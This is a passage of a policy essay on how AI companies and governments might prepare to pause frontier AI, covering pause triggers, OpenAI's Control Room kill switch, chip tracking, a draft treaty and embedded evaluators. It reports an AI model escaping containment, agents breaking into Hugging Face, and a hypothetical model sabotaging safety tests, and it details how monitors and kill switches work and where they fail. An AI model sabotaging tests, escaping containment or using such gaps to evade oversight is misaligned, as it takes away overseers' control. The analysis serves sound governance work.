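In December the six companies accepted deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by the end of the month. By January 31, they are to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a first board review. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. Still, the accord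 names the parties and begins to provide outside inspection, both of which a conditional promise needs. Such a promise would also need a trigger and a list of activities to stop, which the accord does not provide.

### Washington and Beijing

Promises between governments avoid the antitrust problem, and each government could apply the same rule to all its companies. The United States and China took tentative steps in autumn 2026. After a September summit, the US announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. But by October 2, Trump was rejecting calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

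Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front*, Catherine Thorbecke reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks contained that agreement.

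These statements name two parties but leave out most of what a conditional promise needs. Bessent's version is the most specific, but it concerns how armies use AI and would not slow its development. The incident channel could be more useful, because one government could use it to warn the other that a model had failed a dangerous-capability test. Neither government has promised to stop anything if it receives such a warning. Trump would also have trouble keeping such a promise while he relies on American companies to police themselves, because any of them could refuse to stop.

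### Can the condition ever be met?

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Wants a Global AI Pause If Everyone Else Does* reports critics' complaint that Anthropic's June promise put the burden of restraint on the whole industry instead of on the company raising the alarm. The analyst Rob Enderle called enforcing such a pause "practically impossible". If he is right, Anthropic gets credit for a sacrifice it will never have to make, and can blame its rivals when it keeps developing AI.

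A promise to stop if others stop is less likely to take effect when its condition is more demanding. If each rival independently had a 70 percent chance of joining, two rivals would both join about half the time, but five would all join only 17 percent of the time. A company that wanted its condition met could offer a short pause if two named rivals joined and a longer one if five did. Anthropic's condition is very demanding because it involves labs in several countries and requires verification that does not yet exist.

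A company can also show that it means its promise by sacrificing something to make the condition achievable. Anthropic has done some of this by accepting embedded evaluators before its rivals had to. But Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI was both undesirable and infeasible, which makes it easier to believe that Anthropic would slow down with its rivals than that it would stop with them.

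In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause, and a company could withdraw a conditional promise too. But Anthropic withdrew its promise because it might have had to stop while its rivals continued, which a conditional promise never requires. A contract with a shared auditor would make withdrawal harder, but it would also increase antitrust risk.

A condition can put pressure on those who refuse to meet it, even while it remains unmet. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, takes effect only when 44 listed countries have ratified it. It is still not in force, but anyone can look up which of those countries have not ratified it. Anthropic's promise names no rivals, so it cannot put this kind of pressure on any of them.

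## What the machinery for a pause consists of

A promise to stop if others stop is useful only if somebody can tell when to stop, give the order and check that everyone has obeyed. Suppose in 2027 a company discovers that its newest model has been sabotaging the company's safety tests. Rivals are a few months from building something similar, and the American and Chinese governments both want every frontier developer to stop training until researchers understand the problem. The table follows this pause from discovery to restart.

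| Stage | What it needs | What exists in December 2026 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the danger | Tests and monitoring whose results reach outsiders | Monitoring by companies, and outside evaluators at Anthropic | A common scale, and a duty to tell rivals and governments |
| Deciding | An agreed trigger, and someone with authority to act on it | Proposals from OpenAI and Amodei | A limit with a number attached, and a law |
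| Ordering the stop | A way to halt work at every developer | OpenAI's switch for its own research | An order that reaches every company's chips |
| Checking compliance | Knowledge of where chips are and what they are doing | Shipment records and methods of inspection | Secure chips that report on themselves, and inspectors with a right of entry |
| Responding to a breach | Quick investigation and credible penalties | Sanctions, export controls and espionage | Penalties and a judge that the parties have accepted in advance |
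| Restarting | A safety standard, and someone to apply it | Companies' own reviews | A standard that binds every party |

Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, assess the technical part of this work. They are researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. They list 35 measures and judge that 15 face no technological hurdles, 12 need significant effort, and 8 lack even a working prototype. The ratings don't cover political obstacles. For example, nothing technical prevents inspectors from visiting a data centre, but no treaty obliges the United States or China to let them in.

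### Noticing the danger

At OpenAI, software reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts, and other programs monitor the model's internal state. They pass anything suspicious to an automated investigator that can alert staff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

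Known attacks are easier to catch than unknown ones. Anthropic tested its monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, against 40 simulated attacks. The monitoring caught 8 of them in all ten trials and 20 in none. A company with similar monitoring could easily miss the sabotage in the imagined case, and then nobody would call for a pause.

People outside the company also have to learn about the sabotage. Barnett and colleagues think mandatory capability reports, outside evaluations and protected channels for whistleblowers are all technically ready. But the White House Accord does not require a company to tell its rivals, so they might first hear about the sabotage from the press.

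### A number to stop at

Nobody can predict when a model will fail a safety test, but OpenAI has proposed a trigger that developers could anticipate. On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes two principles behind the proposal: the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a lab would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it.

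Their preferred yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had recommended eight days earlier (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it with reinforcement learning. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts after the first stage. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first token of a test text, p₂ to the second and so on, then over N tokens

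loss = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of this loss, and lower values are better. At a loss of 0.69, perplexity is about 2, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks pretraining could conceivably bring another burst of advances as soon as 2027. A first limit on loss would have to be above 0.70 to take effect before those abilities arrive, and the labs might have only months to agree on it.

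Measuring loss has one clear advantage over measuring compute. If a lab finds a more efficient way to pretrain, it gets a lower loss from the same chips, an improvement that a limit on compute would not capture. A commenter from the evaluation group METR makes this point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), but is not sure that perplexity is the right metric for pacing.

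On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's loss curve along with several objections. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss leaves out everything the model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures below, from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), compare loss with Anthropic's internal capability index.

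| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

If the labs had agreed never to go below a loss of 0.89, they would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable of the two.

Kaplan also objects that a lab can change its score through the way it trains the model or formats the test. His most serious objection is that labs that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path" (quoted in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point*, which The Rupture Brief published in 2026). In that case the limit would slow the labs down but push them towards methods that are harder to control.

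Each lab also measures loss on its own private code, so outsiders can compare how fast two labs' scores are falling but not the scores themselves. A neutral evaluator could probably solve this by testing every lab's pretrained model on the same secret text, scoring per character because models divide text into tokens differently. The problem with reinforcement learning would remain, so Kaplan wants to combine measures of a model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last may be the hardest to keep up to date, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

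### Who may order a stop

Once somebody has noticed the danger, an official needs the legal power to act. In November, Amodei published an outline for American legislation with five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks whenever it starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models.
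3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company admits outside evaluators, as Anthropic already does.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company has to wait before it uses a much more capable model to improve future ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The law limits how fast capabilities advance.

Amodei would also let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk. This power matters most in the imagined case, because the dangerous model is still inside the company. He wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secretive decisions. A full process could take months, so the government would also need an emergency power to stop the work first and hear objections afterwards. Aviation regulators used such a power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

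Lifland supports the blocking power but expects disputes over its use, because no one can assess these risks well. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland prefers to cap the compute companies use for AI research. Officials can enforce a cap without first proving that a particular model is dangerous, but a cap also holds back companies whose work is safe.

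The speed limit would keep a new model from helping to build its successor for 60 to 90 days, a wait that regulators could extend. It would apply without anyone having to declare an emergency. Officials would have that time to decide whether to block the model, and the power to extend the wait comes close to a power to pause.

Lifland's group estimates that a wait of this length would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it applied throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule covers every small improvement. Amodei's version applies to models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to escape it with a series of upgrades that each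 fell just short of that threshold.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), the statistician quoted earlier on Bostrom's paper, finds a 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He optimistically allows for six more generations of Claude before the critical point. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six of 90 days about a year and a half. These totals are upper limits on the delay, since work with the previous model would continue during each wait.

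Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly set a minimum, leaving states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits. California, where several of the leading companies are based, could then act before the federal government did. But no American law could stop a Chinese lab, so in the imagined case the Chinese government would have to issue a parallel order.

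### One company's switch

OpenAI has built a system to carry out a stop order within its own research. It did so after a kill switch failed during a model's escape in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job that uses a model to generate output, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

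凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026) describes how OpenAI's Control Room stops a job. The monitoring software sends Control Room the job's identification number. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it does not. A change in permission can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the check relies on stored permissions that are slightly out of date. If Control Room breaks down or somebody tampers with it, all the jobs it controls lose their permission until it is working again.

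The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to stop. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious behaviour, and an international decision could take weeks. A faster switch would therefore do little to bring about a frontier-wide pause sooner.

The switch also covers only part of what a pause would have to stop. Reinforcement learning needs a constant supply of model output, so refusing requests for that output stops it. Pretraining mostly doesn't need model output, so a company would need another method to stop it. The switch wouldn't stop a stolen copy of a model on someone else's computers, because the copy could run without Control Room's permission. And nobody outside OpenAI can give the order, so a government that wanted all developers to stop would have to rely on each company to use its own switch.

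A wider switch could be built into the chips. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips that need a valid licence to run, according to Axios. Governments could then start a pause by declining to renew the licences. Versions of the technology exist, but engineers would have to strengthen them against determined attack, and countries would have to agree to put them in every advanced chip.

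Chips already in use would lack the feature, but they could soon provide only a small share of the world's AI compute. Barnett and colleagues cite a 2025 forecast that this compute would grow tenfold in two years. At that rate, if every chip made from today needed a licence, those chips would provide 90 percent of all AI compute in two years. If compute grew only fivefold, they would provide 80 percent.

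### Finding the chips

Inspectors cannot check what a chip is doing until they know where it is. Only dozens of highly advanced factories make the leading AI chips, so the best place to start counting chips is at those factories. Manufacturers and distributors can report where each shipment goes, and governments can require owners to keep their chips in a small number of registered data centres. Barnett and colleagues consider shipment tracking and inspections ready to use, and they urge governments to begin soon because every unrecorded shipment adds to the chips inspectors have to trace later.

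Once chips are in a registered building, inspectors can check a sample. Suppose a data centre should hold 100,000 chips and the owner has secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere. If the inspectors look for 300 randomly chosen chips, they have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If the owner has moved only 100, they need to look for about 3,000 to have the same chance. Neither check would find chips that the owner never declared. For those, governments would have to rely on shipment records, satellite images, electricity use, informants and spies.

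A trusted server could also estimate a chip's location. The server sends the chip a coded message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most about 1,000 kilometres away by cable. This could reveal that someone had moved a chip to another continent, but not which building it was in. The method would fail if someone extracted the key or disconnected the chip, although a chip that stops replying is a reason to investigate. Barnett and colleagues rate the method's readiness as low. A chip security bill, one of three that Mowshowitz lists Amodei as supporting, might speed up its development.

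Their simplest alternative is to stop making new AI chips. Rival states could easily verify that a factory had shut down, because such factories are huge and their electricity use is visible from outside. Barnett and colleagues think halting production could delay dangerous AI by decades if it began early enough. In the imagined case, a halt would come too late to help by itself, because the companies would already own enough chips to build the next model.

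### Seeing what the chips do

A pause on training would let companies keep running existing models for customers, so inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart. In a large training run, thousands of chips exchange data constantly, while chips that serve customers can work in small groups. Inspectors could therefore look for training by measuring power use and network traffic from outside, without reading the company's code. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, which would slow a large training run much more than it would slow serving customers. For a closer check, the company could save copies of a model during training, and inspectors could repeat a randomly chosen stretch of the run to see whether they got the same result.

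Each of these checks has gaps. A company could disguise its power use or adopt training methods that need less communication. Reinforcement learning is especially hard to recognise because the model spends much of the time producing output, as it does when serving customers. Repeating a stretch of training verifies the run the company declared but cannot reveal another run elsewhere.

Sometimes a pause would have to restrict running models as well as training them. If the model in the imagined case can already do AI research, stopping only training would leave thousands of copies free to look for better algorithms. Barnett and colleagues suggest limiting what work chips may do and instructing models not to speed up AI research. Where only training needs to be restricted, hardware that can run models but not train them efficiently would let customers use AI on chips that are of little use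 to a developer trying to cheat.

A pause also needs a definition of the work it forbids. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that would slow progress even if companies relabelled their projects to escape it. Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be safest, but it would leave no compute for safety research or customers, so Westover and Sheffield allow some exceptions. They count doubtful cases as capabilities work and ignore activities that use very little compute.

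If governments have not prepared these checks before a crisis, the pause will have to be cruder. In Barnett and colleagues' "Last-minute Wake-up" plan, world leaders act only after AI has become very advanced and done serious harm. Depending on how good verification technology is by then, they might permit only work that inspectors can verify or switch the chips off completely. People would then lose medical and business uses of AI that the pause was not meant to stop.

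### Securing models and ideas

Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that contains everything the model has learned. Anyone who steals the weights gets the model without having to train it, so even if a pause stopped all training, a thief could still get a stronger model. Developers would have to protect the weights from outsiders, their own staff and the model itself. Barnett and colleagues think this protection still needs significant work. They also propose models that run only on particular hardware and models that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, but neither has a working prototype.

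Restricting access is easier. A company can run a dangerous model on its own computers for a limited group of users instead of publishing the weights.

Ideas are harder to contain than model weights because a new training method may fit in a short document or one researcher's memory. Governments could ban certain lines of research or monitor researchers' computers, and Barnett and colleagues consider tracking where key researchers are. These measures would be far more intrusive than counting chips, but without them a limit on compute becomes weaker every year as training methods improve.

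### A draft treaty

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's governance team published a complete draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Lifland cites it as an example of the kind of deal he wants the United States to seek. The United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts training and dangerous research, while people could keep using safe existing AI.

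The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations in a run:

- Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.
- They permit runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations only under monitoring.
- They ban further training of an existing model above 10²³ operations.
- Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, the leading AI chip of 2023, have to register it and keep it in a monitored facility.

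The ceiling on training compute is very low. By a common estimate, OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, which is 20 times the ceiling, so nobody could legally repeat the training of a model released in 2023. Inspectors would check registered facilities and verify how owners used their chips. Members could also demand an inspection of a site they suspected, and the agreement would protect whistleblowers. A technical body could revise the thresholds.

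The limit of 16 chips makes sense given the limit on training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically achieve perhaps 40 percent of that. At that rate, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so anyone trying to cheat would need many hidden clusters or one large one.

The governance team believed the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could weaken it. The team also acknowledged that the political will did not exist.

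### Better algorithms and smaller runs

Carlsmith cites a rate of progress in algorithms that halves the compute needed for the same result every eight months. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ operations in December 2026 would achieve what took almost 3 × 10²⁴ when the draft appeared. The table shows how long a hidden cluster of H100s would need for runs of different sizes. The last column assumes that algorithms keep improving at that rate for two years.

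| Hidden chips | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for the same result as 10²⁶ after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 495 years | 62 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 8 years | 1 year |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 9.5 months | 36 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 4 days |

If inspectors need six months to find 10,000 hidden chips, they would catch a run of 10²⁶ operations in time today, but not two years from now. The technical body could keep lowering the thresholds, but eventually the limits would cover computers that ordinary people and universities own. A ban on research into algorithms would slow this down. If the ban halved the rate of progress, the last column would describe the situation after four years instead of two.

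Smaller training runs cause a related problem, because a developer that already has a capable model can use them to improve it through reinforcement learning or distillation. OpenAI's o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 15.5 points higher on Anthropic's index. For this reason, the draft treaty sets a stricter limit for existing models, and a government that controls compute also has to control access to weights.

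### Evaluators inside the companies

Measurements from outside a data centre may show that a company is training something without showing what it is. Evaluators embedded in the company could find out by reading internal documents and talking to staff, and Anthropic has begun to let such evaluators in. Amodei calls embedding them the key step for verifying any promise about pacing.

Anthropic plans to admit evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out what they would monitor: how much of AI research AI performs, how well people can oversee and interrupt AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. The data on compute would be the most useful in a pause, because a company that claimed to have stopped training would have to show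 what its chips were doing instead.

Evaluators can miss a project that managers hide from them, especially if it runs on chips in another country. Counting chips and reading documents work better together, since chip records can show that, say, 5,000 chips are unaccounted for, and evaluators can then ask why. Evaluators also need a way to share their findings with other parties without revealing trade secrets. They could report only whether the company is within the agreed limits, but rivals would then have to trust their judgement.

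Embedded evaluators have no power to stop anything. In the imagined case, they could confirm and report the sabotage, but the company or a government would have to act. An American law would not give them access to Chinese labs, and Beijing might see foreign experts with employee-like access as spies. The two countries might therefore have to rely on chip counts and inspections that reveal less.

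### When somebody cheats

The first evidence of cheating is likely to be ambiguous. A chip might stop responding, or a data centre might use more power than it should, and an equipment fault could explain either. The parties therefore need the right to inspect a suspicious site within days, and a neutral body to judge whether a breach occurred.

Penalties can escalate. A government could fine a company, cut off its access to chips or shut its data centre. It could respond to a breach by another government with trade sanctions, export controls or a threat to resume development. That threat would often be the most credible of the three, but carrying it out would end the pause for everyone. For a small breach, a limited penalty such as a temporary cut in chip deliveries would be more useful, because the other parties could impose it without ending the agreement.

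Barnett and colleagues describe a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. The draft treaty also provides for protective action against states that move towards superintelligence. States could carry out sabotage without inspectors or a court, but a state that acted on a false alarm could start the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

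A cheat with 10,000 hidden H100s could pass the draft treaty's ceiling in three days, before anyone could respond. The low ceiling makes this less alarming, because the cheat would still need months to reach 10²⁶ operations at current efficiency. A limit set just below the dangerous level would leave no such margin.

### Starting again

In Pachocki's proposal, labs could cross a limit once their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a milestone. The same condition would also work as a rule for ending a pause, if the labs defined the milestone in advance. In the imagined case, they might require monitoring to catch a fixed share of simulated sabotage attempts in tests the model's developer had not seen. Anthropic's result of 8 reliable detections out of 40 shows that such monitoring can fall far short of a demanding standard.

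Researchers would need access to the dangerous model to reach that milestone, so the stop order would have to exempt them. A system like Control Room could do this by permitting particular jobs.

Training could then resume in stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* already divides its safeguards between research, internal use and public release. The neutral body that Carlsmith proposes could ask every company for a safety case before each step. Evaluators and inspectors would have to stay in place throughout, because the first developer to skip a step could gain a lead before the others had restarted.

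## Whether to prepare before deciding to pause

Most of this machinery would take time to build, and no government has agreed to use it. On July 28, 2026, in *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical tools and forms of governance "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They argued that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

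### Who signed, and how they disagreed

Signatories had to prove where they worked, and about 267 of them kept their names off the public list, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). The total rose from 1,134 on the first day (Stan, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, 2026) to 1,324 later (Willison). The best-known signatories were Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind.

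Almost half of the letter's signatories worked at Anthropic. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a tally in which signatories made up about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. The letter is therefore good evidence of what many senior researchers think, but weak evidence about everyone else at these companies.

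OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", which did not commit it to anything now. Anthropic pointed to its June report on recursive self-improvement.

The signatories disagreed about whether to pause. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed despite opposing a stop, and promised to fight any permanent pause. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, did not know whether a slow-down would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause". The signatories could all support the letter because it concerns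 only whether to build the means to pause.

### What the option is worth

Someone who is unsure whether the world will need a pause can still work out whether to prepare for one. Preparing is worthwhile if

p × q × H > C + M

Here p is the chance that the world will need a pause, q is the chance that the machinery will make one work, and H is the harm that a working pause would prevent. C is the cost of building the machinery, and M is the expected harm from its misuse. Strictly, q should include only the improvement over what governments could improvise.

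Suppose, for illustration, that p is 20 percent, preparation raises the chance of a successful pause by 30 percentage points, and a successful pause lowers the risk of human extinction by 10 points. Preparing then lowers the risk by 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6 points. The table shows how this result changes with the first two assumptions.

| Chance that the world needs a pause | Preparation adds 10 points to the chance of success | Adds 30 points | Adds 60 points |
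|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02 points | 0.06 points | 0.12 points |
| 20% | 0.2 points | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 80% | 0.8 points | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |

The financial cost hardly matters. In a world of 8 billion people, 0.6 percentage points is equivalent to 48 million lives, so a $10 billion programme would save a life for about $200. The risk of misuse matters far more. If the machinery added a 1 percent chance of a permanent dictatorship, and someone thought that half as bad as extinction, M would be 0.5 points, which would cancel most of the benefit. Someone who put p at 2 percent would then oppose preparing, while someone who put it at 80 percent would strongly support it.

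A person could reasonably object to giving the world a way to halt AI together, though *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) says nobody should. Particular governments and officials would hold this power on humanity's behalf, and someone can want it to exist without trusting anyone who might get it.

### Starting before the warning

The calculation does not determine when to begin. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the machinery takes 24 months to build and that clear evidence of danger appears 6 months before the danger itself. To finish in time, builders have to start 18 months before the evidence appears. If the danger were due in December 2028, they would have to start in December 2026, although the evidence that could persuade everyone would not appear until June 2028.

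Nobody knows when a warning will come. If it were equally likely to come in any month of the next five years, builders would finish in time in 70 percent of cases if they started today, but in only 50 percent if they started a year from now.

The real building time is uncertain, but 24 months is plausible. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) says that *AI 2040: Plan A*, the project's plan for a US–China agreement, assumes one to two years for verification technology. *Summary*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's April 2026 account of Barnett and Scher's work, says the whole infrastructure could take years and that there may be no warning at all. Political support could also appear suddenly. A commenter on *AI 2040* argues that people who want restraint should have a plan ready for that moment, though he doubts that Plan A is good enough.

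However, some kinds of pause need much less time. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could make American companies slow down today "with essentially no further preparation", although preparing would make the slow-down cheaper and more effective. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as starting from a crude stopgap deal that governments put together in a rush. If a stopgap could hold while engineers finished better verification, starting preparations late would make the pause worse but not impossible. The lead-time argument is therefore strongest for inspections between countries that distrust each other.

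### An excuse for carrying on

Some people who want to stop immediately worry that preparation gives companies a respectable reason not to stop. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying some releases, and that OpenAI had paused some work, "but neither is stopping". By then, all the frontier companies had adopted the milder word "pacing".

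That month Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reminding them of older and firmer promises. Mowshowitz reproduces the letter in *The Pacing of the Frontier*. Sanders quoted Meta's 2025 statement that it would stop development if a model reached its critical risk threshold and the company could not mitigate the danger. OpenAI had said the same year that it would "halt further development" at its own critical threshold until it had strong safeguards. Sanders argued that the time to stop had come.

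A company that has reached a threshold at which it promised to stop is still bound by that promise while it prepares for a future pause. Stopping now would also need preparation, because a halt without verification would be hard to sustain once one developer suspected another of cheating. But critics are right that the letter sets no deadline, so a company could endorse it and do nothing for years. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the letter but wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government became involved. Whether labs do this is a good test of how serious they are.

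Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book with Yudkowsky, objected to the wording. He wanted the letter to say that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that version, but thought many people would not have signed if the letter had said "stop." The vague wording lets a company delay, but it also brought together people who disagree about pausing.

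### Pauses that nobody needed

A government that is prepared to pause AI might do so too readily. Carlsmith's estimates, used earlier to assess a year of delay, give a rough idea of the harm. Suppose the preparations make a needless one-year pause 20 percentage points more likely. The pause would add a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, so the expected harm is 0.02 percentage points, far below the 0.6-point benefit in the illustration.

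The result is different for long pauses and for people alive today. About 7.5 percent of them would die during a needless ten-year pause. If superintelligence would have saved them all, as Carlsmith assumes, raising the chance of such a pause by 20 percentage points reduces the average chance of survival for people alive today by 1.5 percentage points, more than twice the benefit. The objection is therefore weak against machinery that can order only short pauses. A sunset clause, under which a restriction expires unless somebody renews it, would help keep them short.

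Governments can also interrupt AI without a system designed for it. Nolan reports that in the two months before the letter, the Trump administration restricted frontier models "with few rules or transparency". Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Clear triggers and a right of appeal might have prevented some of this. Preparation could make needless pauses more or less common, depending on whether it adds new powers or limits existing ones.

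### Who would hold the brake

In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, published in the Wall Street Journal on the day the letter appeared, Zuckerberg (2026) argued against concentrating control of AI. His chief scientist had signed the letter. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg predicts more jobs and entrepreneurship if superintelligence is widely distributed* quotes his view that hoping for an enlightened absolute power "hasn't led to safe or positive outcomes".

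Zuckerberg gave a longer version of the argument on August 10, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they didn't deserve to win, but if everyone had one, the courts would become fairer. He thinks the same is true of cybersecurity and business, so society should distribute superintelligence widely and let people check one another. He also warns that any policy that slowed American releases "even by a month" could let foreign models pull ahead.

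The analogy works for lawyers because each can answer the other's arguments. It works less well for biological weapons, which Barnett and Scher think are much easier to make than to defend against. Zuckerberg replies that governments should control physical materials and speed up the development of cures. That would help only if the defences were ready before the weapons.

His essay also gives a reason to want some of the machinery for a pause. He worries that a self-improving AI system could learn to get a hundred times as much intelligence from the same hardware. Running on 2 percent of the world's compute, such a system would have about twice the effective compute of everyone else combined. An unrestrained race could therefore produce the single dominant system he fears. He wants labs to watch self-improving systems carefully and, at any sign of harmful behaviour, to "coordinate and adjust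 appropriately". To do that, they would need shared warnings and some way to check one another's response, both of which a pause would also require.

Carlsmith supports building the capacity to pause, but his most prominent worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. He is less concerned about domestic regulators, because they can approve or stop a product without owning it. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft built by companies that still compete with each other.

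A neutral regulator is much harder to find between rival countries. To judge whether an American model was safe, an international body might need to see the methods behind it, and American officials would expect any Chinese staff to pass those methods on to China. Governments could avoid the problem by sharing all their research, merging their projects, or letting one dominant country enforce the rules. Carlsmith worries most about the last two, especially if one country or coalition uses AI to gain military supremacy. Policing secret research into algorithms would also require surveillance that he considers much scarier than tracking chips.

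Plan A tries to solve the problem with openness. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains that countries would let one another see their AI research, so each could keep its own regulator and negotiate over differences in the rules. No central body would have to keep secrets. But a country in the lead would have to give up whatever advantage its secrets provide, and Carlsmith expects its security officials to resist that.

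Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers critics who called Plan A's tracking of chips a "global panopticon". The answer is persuasive for chips, because they come from factories in known places and mostly sit in large data centres. It would not justify monitoring what researchers write or say to each other.

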